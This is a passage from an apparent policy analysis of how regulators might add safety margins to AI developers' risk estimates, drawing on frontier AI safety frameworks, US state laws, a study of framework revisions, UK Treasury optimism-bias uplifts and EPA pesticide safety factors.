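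Google DeepMind accepts that its tests need to be conservative to allow for under-elicitation, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for automated AI research, where it may rely on evidence of its own progress because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder than Google does. The reasoning about effort is sound, but a company can find its own progress hard to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration figure showed.

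Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, includes no margin in its capability thresholds or in its list of what a Risk Report must contain. Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would have a similar effect. The lack of a margin in the policy doesn't show that Anthropic reports none to the AI Office, because the company deals with stricter legal requirements in separate documents.

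OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California law and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* is one of the documents in which the Future of Life Institute recorded no safety margin. OpenAI has acted more cautiously than that might suggest. It went public about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), because it could not yet rule out critical abilities. Acting on such doubt works as a safety margin, but a regulator could not easily reproduce it because its size depends on how much doubt the company considers enough.

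Ziosi and colleagues' finding therefore needs some qualification, since developers do make allowances for uncertainty. But they mostly have not published the size of those allowances, or a limit precise enough for adding a margin of, say, 20% to a risk estimate to have a clear effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median total was 18%, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

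### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments, but largely lets them decide the content. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it preserved "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The law doesn't require a framework to include a safety margin, but a developer that includes one has to apply it.

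The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's breach of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, for example when a company has promised only to act "as appropriate." Developers also have a reason to avoid writing precise margins into their frameworks, because doing so gives the state a clear rule to enforce against them.

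SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is a fair rule for deciding whom to punish, but it does almost nothing about optimism bias, which produces honest errors. A company that sincerely reported a risk of 1 in 5,000 when the true risk was 1 in 1,000 would probably have broken no rule. The EU's margin would at least require the company to allow for such an error.

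New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it was to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

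Both laws face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so an override needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In a June proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should displace state law only in the specific functions it takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and that complying with federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law. A broad override would remove disclosure duties but would not remove any pessimistic adjustments, because neither state requires them.

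### When the developer moves the threshold

All of these rules compare a model with limits that the developer sets and can change. Suppose a regulator doubles every reported risk, and a developer reports a risk of 1 in 1,500 against its own limit of 1 in 1,000. The adjusted risk is 1 in 750, so the model fails. If the developer then relaxes its limit to 1 in 700, the model passes even with the adjustment. A regulator that checks only the risk estimate will not notice that the limit has changed.

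*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) found that when developers revise their safety frameworks, they mostly make them easier to satisfy. The study collected frameworks from twelve developers and compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document.

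Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. They would not for 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not the change, and in the rest it mentioned neither. Accounts omitted 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

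In one change from the study, Google DeepMind removed the number and the dates from its threshold for automated research. The threshold had been "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from its 2020–2024 rates, and it became only acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Under a threshold worded like that, Anthropic's August figure of 1.97 could have passed or failed with any margin, depending on who interpreted the threshold.

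The exact percentages are open to some doubt because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no second person coded the documents independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a change had been announced fully or only in part. Counting by section of a framework instead of by individual commitment lowers the unannounced share from 64% to 49%. Zhu makes no claim about motive, since the people who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe additions.

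Some looser commitments may also be improvements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. That argument is serious and Anthropic made it openly, but Zhu found that a reader could not have fully identified 58 of the revision's 86 material changes from the company's account. One of the 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. By contrast, Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.

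Existing law only partly addresses these changes. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the developer to list every commitment it changed. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. With so few revisions, this shows only that the law did not bring an obvious improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy, but did not do so for the large one in February.

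A list would show that a developer had moved a threshold but would not stop the developer from using the new one. A regulator that wanted an adjustment to have a lasting effect could keep judging models by the old threshold until the developer had justified the change. The AI Office is well placed to do this, because signatories must give it each new version of their frameworks, unredacted, within five business days. This problem does not arise in US aviation because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

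## The UK Treasury's uplift for optimistic project estimates

Under the EU Code, AI developers must include a safety margin but can choose its size. The UK Treasury has been more specific about public works since 2003. Its *Green Book*, the government's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials proposing a project to raise their cost estimate by a percentage that depends on the type of project. This percentage, called an uplift, is based on how far similar projects overran in the past. The uplift is a rebuttable default, since officials can lower it by showing that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

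### From a hidden allowance to an explicit one

The Treasury used to allow for optimism indirectly, through the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which appraisers scale down future costs and benefits. The recommended rate was 6%, which included an unstated allowance for the risks of public procurement, according to Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy that the Treasury had commissioned to help revise the Green Book, objected that a single rate ignores differences in risk between projects, and that a high rate favours projects that put off their costs, because it makes those costs look smaller. At 6%, a bill of £100 million due in 20 years counts as £31 million today. At 3.5%, the rate the Treasury now recommends, it counts as £50 million.

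The 2003 Green Book introduced an explicit correction for optimistic estimates. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* says appraisers should adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration, preferably using their own department's data on past projects. If they have no such data, they use Mott MacDonald's table of percentages.

### The study behind the percentages

Mott MacDonald began with 80 large projects from the previous 20 years, but only 50 had records good enough to analyse. Each had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. They included prisons, hospitals, roads and the extension of London's Jubilee Line. For each one, the consultants compared the final figure with the estimate in the business case, the document that seeks approval for a project:

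optimism bias = (actual − estimated) ÷ estimated × 100%

The consultants converted costs to the prices of a single year so that inflation would not count as optimism. On average, conventionally procured projects cost 47% more to build than their business cases had estimated, and construction took 17% longer. The consultants then recommended an upper and a lower percentage for each type of project.

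| Project type | Capital cost, lower to upper | Construction time, lower to upper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |
| Outsourcing | 0–41% (operating cost) | none given |

For capital costs, the upper figure is roughly the average past overrun, not a worst case. Appraisers start from it because it represents a project whose managers have done little about the usual risks. The lower figure is what a well-run project should reach by the time the government signs the main contract. It depends more on judgement because it allows for improvements in practice that Mott MacDonald had noticed.

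The fifty projects were spread over six types, so some types had few projects, and there was less data on equipment and outsourcing than on buildings and civil engineering. One project greatly affected the recorded average of 214% for equipment, and another, which had run into a major environmental problem, strongly influenced the figure for standard civil engineering. The consultants could not always tell whether an estimate already contained a contingency. The business cases also came from different stages of planning, and overruns tend to be larger when measured from an earlier estimate. There is still little doubt that the estimates were too optimistic, but the 200% figure is much less certain than it looks.

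### Earning a smaller uplift

The Treasury gives the example of a specialist hospital with an estimated capital cost of £100 million. It counts as a non-standard building, so the appraiser starts with a 51% uplift, which raises the forecast to £151 million. The guidance divides the overrun among causes, such as an inadequate business case (23%) and disputes and claims (11%). The appraiser gives each cause a mitigation factor between 0, if nobody has done anything about it, and 1, if it is fully under control.

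Suppose the hospital trust considers only contractors that have already delivered a project of this kind. That deals with the risk of a poor contractor and removes its 5% share. A design that has recently worked elsewhere removes another 3%, research into demand 6%, and good knowledge of the site 1%. The business case follows best practice but needs more detail, so the appraiser gives it a factor of 0.4, which removes 9.2% of the overrun instead of the full 23%. Together these reductions come to about 24%:

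51% × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 39%

The forecast falls to £139 million, plus nearly £0.9 million for the precautions. An independent party should verify the evidence before the reduction counts. If the uplift is still high at the appraisal, the approving body should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as further research.

Less than £1 million of work has taken £12 million off the trust's forecast, which is a good incentive to do the work. But the reduction has a weaker basis than the starting figure of 51%, which comes from what buildings actually cost. The share for each cause depended a good deal on the judgement of people Mott MacDonald interviewed, and the factor of 0.4 is an opinion about the quality of a document. The trust also can't control the economy, legislation, technology and other outside influences, which account for 27% of the overrun on this type of building. If it dealt perfectly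 with everything else, the uplift would still be about 14%, whereas the guidance's target is 4% when the trust signs the contract. Some outside uncertainty will have gone by then, but an appraiser who reaches 4% is probably assuming some good luck.

### Choosing an acceptable chance of overrun

The Department for Transport hired Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large infrastructure projects, to produce better figures for its own projects. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) grouped 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels into reference classes, which are sets of past projects similar enough for their errors to show how far off a new estimate may be. For each class, he calculated the share of projects that stayed within a given overrun. Of the road projects, 80% overran by 32% or less, so a planner who adds 32% to the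 budget for a new road accepts about a 20% chance of exceeding the larger budget.

| Accepted chance of overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

A motorway with an estimate of £100 million thus gets a budget of £115 million if the department accepts even odds, and £132 million if it wants the chance of an overrun down to 20%. For a £300 million metro line, the budgets are £420 million and £471 million. (The guidance prints the last figure as £504 million, which is the result for a 10% chance.)

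Unlike Mott MacDonald's table, this method separates the correction for bias from the safety margin. For rail, the first 40 percentage points of uplift bring the estimate to the median outcome of past projects. The next 17 are a margin, whose size depends on how much the decision-maker minds an overrun. Flyvbjerg recommended accepting even odds of an overrun only for those willing to take a high risk, or for funders of many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another. A single project with no other money to draw on needs the larger uplift. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk is closer to the position of the single project, because the safety of other models doesn't offset the harm from a disastrous one.

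Even for a funder with many projects, the median overrun may be the wrong basis for an uplift. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) gave the department newer figures from a larger sample. The median rail project overran the estimate in its final business case by 19%, but the mean overrun was 30% because a few projects had very large overruns. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) argued that the mean is the right basis for economic appraisal. A 19% uplift would be enough for half of the projects but would leave the programme as a whole short of money.

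Only three of the 46 rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data were British. He found no significant difference between them and the foreign projects, but such a small sample was unlikely to reveal one. He also suspected that managers of projects with bad overruns were less willing to release their figures, so he concluded that his uplifts were on the low side. METR's reviews of AI developers may have the same selection bias.

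Flyvbjerg was stricter than the Treasury about lowering the uplift. Mott MacDonald believed that estimates had improved over the 20 years it studied and that good management deserved credit. Flyvbjerg replied that overruns on transport projects had stayed high for 70 years, and that planners should lower an uplift only on firm evidence, ideally from audits of finished projects. He allowed exceptions for individual projects with unusually thorough risk analysis, if the budget reflected that analysis, for example with a higher cost per mile than earlier projects. His test is better because a mitigation factor lowers the uplift for precautions a promoter has taken, whether or not those precautions have ever reduced an overrun.

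### Did the corrected estimates come out right?

The most direct evidence comes from *Optimism Bias Study* (2015), by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, which the Department for Transport commissioned. It examined 2,050 projects by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. Under its guidelines, Network Rail added 60% to the most likely cost at the earliest stage of a project. Final costs averaged 3% above the forecasts that included this allowance, and 78% of projects cost no more than forecast. Across all stages, which had different allowances, final costs averaged 7% above forecast. A fixed percentage seems to have removed most of the average error.

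That conclusion relies partly on an assumption that staff followed the guidelines on average, because Network Rail had not recorded the allowance for each project. De Reyck and colleagues also removed projects that had cost over 500% more than forecast or over 50% less, treating these as data errors or major changes of scope. Half of the projects cost about £509,000 or less. The Department for Transport noted that the study left out the large improvement schemes then under way because they were unfinished, and that HS2, the high-speed railway, used detailed risk assessment instead of percentage uplifts. The study therefore provides little evidence about the projects most likely to overrun badly.

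In 26% of cases, the final cost exactly matched the early forecast, which is suspicious because forecasts are rarely that accurate. Staff may have copied the forecast into the record as the final cost, or project teams may have spent their whole budgets. Flyvbjerg had warned of the second possibility, and De Reyck and colleagues recommended keeping uplifts out of individual project budgets for this reason. They preferred to use an uplift to check whether a project would still be worthwhile at the higher cost, and to hold the reserve centrally for a whole group of projects.

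De Reyck and colleagues also thought that quantitative risk assessment should gradually replace the uplift as a project developed. In such an assessment, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and cost of each event, and run a computer simulation to see how the total might vary. This is hard to do well before the project's scope is settled, so they recommended an uplift of 64% on the basic estimate for the first two planning stages. For the next three stages they recommended 18%, 9% and 4% on top of the average result of the risk assessment. Those last three figures would have been zero if the assessments had been good enough, but engineers may have set the ranges for their cost estimates too narrow. The study therefore supports a crude default for early estimates and detailed analysis for later ones, provided that someone has compared the analysis with actual costs.

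A uniform percentage also doesn't account for differences between projects. Those that Network Rail carried out largely by itself matched their forecasts overall, while those involving a consortium exceeded theirs by 12%, so an allowance that was right for the first group was too small for the second.

Newer data suggest that some of the uplifts were out of date. Oxford Global Projects found that road projects overran by 22% on average from the final business case, but the department's uplift at that stage was 3%. In their 2021 review, De Reyck and colleagues suggested that the gap might arise because the department adds its uplift to a risk-assessed figure, whereas Oxford Global Projects measured from the basic estimate. That explanation doesn't work well for computer systems, where the department was still using the 200% uplift for early estimates but the new average overrun was 69%. The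 reviewers, three of whom had worked on the rail study, wrote that the old figure "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)". That figure, which depended heavily on one project, had been in official use for nearly two decades. The reviewers also wanted a statistical comparison of forecasts made by Flyvbjerg's method with actual costs since 2004, which would show much more directly whether the uplifts had worked.

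### The Edinburgh tram

A default correction does nothing if the promoter leaves it out, as Edinburgh's tram project showed. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the line from the airport to Newhaven was initially budgeted at £545 million and due to open in 2011. A shorter line, from the airport to York Place, opened in 2014. The public inquiry under Lord Hardie put its cost at £835.7 million, 53% more than the initial budget for the longer line. According to The Herald, the inquiry criticised Tie, the council's project company, for failing to follow the guidance on optimism bias in various versions of the business case, which led it to underestimate the cost.

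Flyvbjerg's rail figures give a rough idea of what the guidance could have achieved. Uplifts of 40% and 57% would have raised the £545 million budget to £763 million and £856 million. The larger uplift would have just covered the shortened line, but probably not the full one. The comparison is loose because the initial budget may already have included some allowance for risk and the final figure covers more than construction. The Independent reported that the cost was previously thought to be £776 million, and that the inquiry reached its higher figure by including borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims.

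Even the size of the overrun depends on the starting point. STV News' *Trams cost 'underestimated by £231m' amid 'litany of failures'* gives £231 million in its headline but describes the project as £400 million over budget in the text, and subtracting the initial budget from the inquiry's estimate gives £291 million. An auditor can still settle which figure to use, because each one compares an estimate with actual spending. The business case for the later extension to Newhaven included £50 million for optimism bias.

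### How promoters might respond

A promoter who knows that the Treasury will add 51% can lower the basic estimate to offset it. If a hospital must cost less than £150 million to win approval, the estimate before the uplift must be below about £99 million. Before the uplift existed, Mott MacDonald found evidence on several occasions that promoters had aimed their cost estimates at the figure needed for approval. However, most of the people Flyvbjerg interviewed about local transport projects attributed the neglect of risks more to routine than to an intention to cheat.

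Later studies of early rail estimates did not recommend uplifts larger than the Treasury's original 66% for non-standard civil engineering. De Reyck and colleagues report that the consultancy Halcrow recommended 66% for rail renewals and 55% for improvements in 2009, and their own figure was 64%. This is mild evidence against widespread gaming, because if promoters had responded to the uplift by lowering their estimates, the gap between basic estimates and final costs should have widened, and the recommended uplifts should have risen. However, the studies covered different projects, and the 64% figure relies on the assumption that Network Rail staff had added the standard allowances. Better forecasting could also have hidden some deliberate lowering of estimates.

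Promoters also had a reason to keep their estimates realistic, because a low estimate could win approval and later leave them with costs they could not afford. The Department for Transport's *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs* (2006) warned that promoters would increasingly have to pay for later cost increases themselves, and noted that the government had withdrawn funding from a number of schemes after large increases.

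Some critics worried instead that the allowances were too generous. TransportXtra's *Treasury rethinks optimism bias amid fears it fuels cost increases* (2011) reported government concern that uplifts and contingencies were pushing up the cost of transport projects. In Local Transport Today's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects. The rail figures give this objection some support, because if a simple project gets the same percentage as a complex one, it will look like worse value than it is.

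### The 2026 rules

The Treasury kept the uplift when it revised the Green Book in February 2026. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, explains that appraisers must still explicitly raise their estimates of cost and time. They should use their own organisation's evidence, or the generic percentages if they have none. In the worked example, a non-standard civil engineering project estimated at £100 million gets an uplift of 66%, the average that Mott MacDonald recorded in 2002.

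The example reduces the uplift by the cost of a specific risk that the team prevents, rather than by using shares of past overruns and mitigation factors as the hospital example does. The project team identifies one risk that would add £30 million to the cost and spends £10 million on a measure that fully prevents it. The uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the project's own cost rises to £110 million. The remaining £36 million becomes a contingency in the financial part of the business case.

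This is easier to follow and harder to satisfy with general assurances of good management. But the size of the reduction now depends on the team's own valuation of the risk, so a team that wanted a smaller uplift could exaggerate the dangers it had averted. The formula for contingency may also discourage teams from looking for risks, because it adds the remaining uplift to the value of any known risk that the team has not prevented. On a literal reading, a team that found the £30 million risk and could not prevent it would need a contingency of up to £96 million, while a team that never noticed the risk would need only £66 million. An AI regulator that copied this formula would penalise developers for reporting risks they had not yet prevented.

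### Correcting a public body and correcting a company

The Treasury applies its uplift to departments and other public bodies that want public money. It can make the uplift a condition of funding and ask for the final accounts afterwards. If the uplift is too high, the public sector may lose a worthwhile project or tie up money it could have used elsewhere, but the government bears that loss itself.

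An AI regulator would be correcting a private company's estimate for a product the company has paid to develop. It would need legal authority to do so, and a company facing a costly delay would have good reason to challenge the size of the correction. The Treasury could keep its 200% uplift for computer systems for years without facing such a challenge, but a regulator that delayed a model because of a similar figure would have to explain why one bad project should count for so much.

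## Default safety factors for chemicals

Chemical regulators have adjusted private companies' safety evidence by fixed rules since the 1950s. A company that wants to sell a pesticide generally pays for the tests, most of them on animals, and the regulator divides the dose that seemed harmless by uncertainty factors. Their combined value is usually 100. Like the Treasury's uplift, each factor is a default that good enough data can reduce. Toxicologists settled on round numbers, however, while the Treasury based its percentages on the costs of past projects.

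### From an animal study to a safe dose

In a typical study, toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses and note the highest dose at which they see no harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides this figure to get a reference dose, the daily amount that people could probably take in throughout their lives without appreciable harm:

reference dose = highest dose with no observed harm ÷ (A × H × S × L × D)

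| Factor | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| A: animal to human | People may be more sensitive than the test animals |
| H: variation among people | Some people are more sensitive than the average person |
| S: short to long exposure | A 90-day study may miss harm that takes years to appear |
| L: no harmless dose found | Even the lowest dose tested did some harm, so the true harmless dose is lower |
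| D: gaps in the data | A missing study might have shown harm at a lower dose |

EPA applies only the factors that a case needs. If it lacks good data on the chemical, it typically sets each factor at 10 or 3. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, says the combined divisor ranges from 10 to 3,000. (Two factors of 3 count as 10, because 3 is roughly the square root of 10.) Actual values vary more. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, the philosophers Clausen and Cantwell report factors from 1 to 100 for missing data and usually less than 10 for short studies.

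Suppose that rats in a two-year study show no harm at 50 mg per kg of body weight per day. The study is long and the data are complete, so only the first two factors apply:

50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg per kg per day

That allows 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult and 5 mg for a 10 kg toddler. If the company had run only a 90-day study and EPA had added a factor of 3 for that, the limit would be about 0.17 mg per kg. The company could then triple its limit by paying for the longer study, provided the rats stayed healthy.

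Of these factors, the one for short studies is the closest to a bias correction, because longer exposure seldom does less harm, so a short study is more likely to understate harm than overstate it. The factor for variation among people protects those who are more sensitive than average. The regulator divides by 10 even though the estimate for the average person may be accurate. The factor for data gaps is a preset value for missing evidence.

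These safety factors do not correct for a weak study. If 50 mg harms one rat in ten, a group of ten rats has a 35% chance of showing no harm, while a group of 50 has a chance of about 0.5%. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher "harmless" doses, much as under-elicitation makes an AI model look less capable. Regulators can avoid this by using a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that causes a small fixed amount of harm, and take the lower end of its confidence interval. A small study gives a wide interval and so a stricter limit, which gives the company a reason to run a bigger one.

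### How good is the factor of 10?

The factor of 100 dates from 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the harmless dose of a food additive by that number. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, people now often explain the 100 as one factor of 10 for differences between species and another for differences among humans. This explanation is reasonable, but it was partly developed after the number was proposed.

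In cancer assessments, EPA scaled doses by body surface area instead of weight, which provides a check on the animal-to-human factor of 10. Small animals have more surface for their weight, so the safe dose per kilogram is lower for people, by the cube root of the ratio of body weights. For a 70 kg person, the difference is about 13-fold from a 30 g mouse and 6-fold from a 300 g rat. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) gives the same figures and adds that tests of carcinogens on several species provided little basis for choosing between surface area and weight. If surface area is right, a factor of 10 is too small for mouse studies and leaves only a little room in rat studies for any other difference between rats and people.

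The factor for human variation can also be too small. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, cites a 2009 finding by the US National Research Council that human sensitivity can vary more than tenfold. By contrast, companies have measured the difference in sensitivity between young and adult animals for some chemicals and found it to be well under tenfold. But a company has most reason to pay for such a measurement when it expects a favourable result, so the chemicals with data are probably not typical of the rest.

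Nobody has a reliable overall error rate for these safety factors. The National Academies, the council's parent body, describe their accuracy as "largely unknown", whether they are standard defaults or based on data. A roads department can check its estimate against what a road eventually cost, but a toxicologist can't deliberately give thousands of people a pesticide for life, and ordinary illness would hide a small effect in the population. An AI regulator setting a multiplier for catastrophic risk would have the same difficulty checking it against outcomes.

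### Defaults as policy choices

If the evidence doesn't settle the number, someone has to choose it. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. But it recognised that where the evidence fits several assumptions, the assessor's choice among them is partly a matter of policy. It recommended that agencies write these choices down as general guidelines, so that officials would not make them afresh in each case, perhaps to suit the answer they wanted.

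A typical choice is whether to count benign tumours in rats as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. EPA counted them because some become malignant, though Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that most don't. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that used just two values for each of three uncertain quantities, yet its lowest and highest risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000.

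In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the council supported EPA's use of defaults but wanted the agency to explain the basis for each one and state what evidence would justify departing from it. The committee's members disagreed about how strong that evidence should be. Some wanted to keep a cautious default until the case against it was strong, while others wanted to make the fullest use of current science, even if that made the estimate less cautious.

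EPA moved towards the second view in its 2005 guidelines on cancer, which tell assessors to begin with the data and turn to a default only if a gap remains. This order requires the regulator to show that the data are inadequate, rather than requiring a company to show that its evidence is good enough to displace the default. The National Academies went back towards the first view in *Science and Decisions* (2009), which proposed that EPA should drop a default only for an alternative that was "clearly superior". The report also drew attention to unwritten defaults. An agency that leaves an untested chemical out of its calculations in effect assigns it a risk of zero. AI regulators do the same if they adjust the risks a developer reports and ignore the ones it never assessed.

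### The extra factor for children

Congress wrote one default into law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires EPA to apply "an additional tenfold margin of safety" for infants and children when it limits pesticide residues in food. The margin allows for harm before and after birth and for incomplete data. EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it would still keep them safe. In the earlier example, the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 mg per kg, and the company would have to supply the data to raise it again. Naidenko notes that EPA's 2002 guidance referred to a presumption in favour of the extra tenfold margin.

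EPA usually departs from the default. *Children and Pesticides* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered the first 105 decisions. It separately counted organophosphates, older insecticides that can impair the nervous system.

| Extra factor | Organophosphates | Other pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 41 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| More than 10 | 2 | 3 |

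EPA thus applied a factor of at least 10 in about a quarter of cases. The proportion had hardly changed by 2012. GAO's *EPA Children's Health* (2013) found that EPA had used less than the default for 308 of 412 pesticides, or 75%, and more than the default for 3%. GAO used the highest factor for each pesticide, so its count excludes reductions that applied to only some kinds of exposure. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*, Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont later reviewed more than 700 decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found the tenfold factor in only 15% of them.

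These figures don't show by themselves that EPA has been lax, because the default is supposed to give way to good data, and a low rate could mean that companies have supplied them. GAO found in 2000 that pesticides with both missing data and signs of greater sensitivity in the young were the most likely to get a recommendation for the full tenfold factor. Those with missing data alone could get less, and those with neither problem usually got no extra factor. A consultant who examined three high-risk pesticides for GAO judged EPA's work thorough and its conclusions reasonable. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains that the factor can also be reduced when the calculation starts from the dose that harmed young animals, because such a calculation often already accounts for their sensitivity.

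There are also reasons to doubt the reductions. EPA's children's health office took no part in any of the 412 decisions. The five academic experts whom GAO interviewed were surprised at how often EPA had lowered the factor, though the industry scientists were not. Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, examined 47 pesticides other than organophosphates. She found that EPA had applied an extra factor in 5 of the 41 cases where it had assessed long-term exposure through food. She also noticed that although Congress wrote the rule for children, EPA mostly justified the factors it did apply by gaps in the data.

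Courts have mostly tested whether EPA explained its decisions. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled on seven disputed limits. Iowa State University's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* records that the court accepted EPA's data for four and found no adequate explanation for the other three. In 2011 another court rejected EPA's reasons for using 3 instead of 10 in part of its assessment of the insecticide dichlorvos. EPA kept the 3 and wrote a longer explanation, admitting that its earlier shorthand "hid rather than elucidated its reasoning". It later agreed in a settlement to reassess the safe level. By EPA's count, its critics had brought only five legal challenges against more than ten thousand decisions, so courts have reviewed few of its explanations.

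The pyrethroid insecticides show how a group of companies can get the factor reduced in stages. EPA split the factor of 10 into two parts of about 3. One covered the chance that a child's tissues react more strongly to a given amount of the chemical, and the other the chance that a child's body clears it more slowly. EPA removed the first part in 2010. An industry group then submitted a computer model of how the body absorbs and breaks down pyrethroids, and EPA removed the second part in 2019, according to The National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*. Each reduction was based on evidence about the specific uncertainty that part covered, which is a sounder basis than the Treasury's marks for how well a hospital trust had prepared its business case.

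A limit can still change when the safety factor stays the same. In 2019 EPA proposed basing its reference dose for the weedkiller metolachlor on a 1981 rat study, with a harmless dose of 26 mg per kg per day, instead of a 1989 dog study, with a harmless dose of 9.7 mg. The children's factor stayed at 1, but the permitted exposure rose 2.7-fold. A regulator that fixes the size of an adjustment also has to decide which figure to apply it to.

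### Chlorpyrifos and the meaning of "reliable data"

The longest dispute over the children's factor concerns chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate once common in American homes. Manufacturers withdrew it from almost all home use in 2000 because of its effects on children's nervous systems, but farmers kept using it. In 2007 campaigners petitioned EPA to end its use on food. In 2011 EPA was considering a children's factor of 1 for some foods. The agency's children's health office learned of this only from an outsider.

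After reviewing the research on brain development, EPA decided in 2015 to keep the full safety factor of 10 for all organophosphates, because it did not know how the risk to the developing brain changed with dose. Its 2016 assessment of chlorpyrifos used that factor. In 2017 it denied the petition and went back to a factor of 1, relying on a study by the manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences. The study compared the doses at which young and adult rats lost a set share of an enzyme that nerves need. The dose was 0.80 mg per kg per day for female pups and 1.0 for adults, so the pups were about 1.25 times as sensitive.

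Naidenko objects that the study was unpublished, had not been peer reviewed, and came from the company that sold the product. TIME's *The law is there, the will to act isn't* quotes an EPA spokesperson saying, about her research, that the agency uses the default unless "a wealth of high-quality, peer-reviewed data" supports another factor. Her objections are hard to reconcile with that statement. But EPA considered the study well designed, and a company's study can be sound. The more serious problem is that the study measured enzyme levels, whereas EPA had kept the tenfold factor because of possible harm to the developing brain. Even a precise comparison of enzyme levels does not settle whether such harm occurs at lower doses. The reversal was possible under a test of "reliable data" but would have been hard to defend under a test of "clearly superior" evidence.

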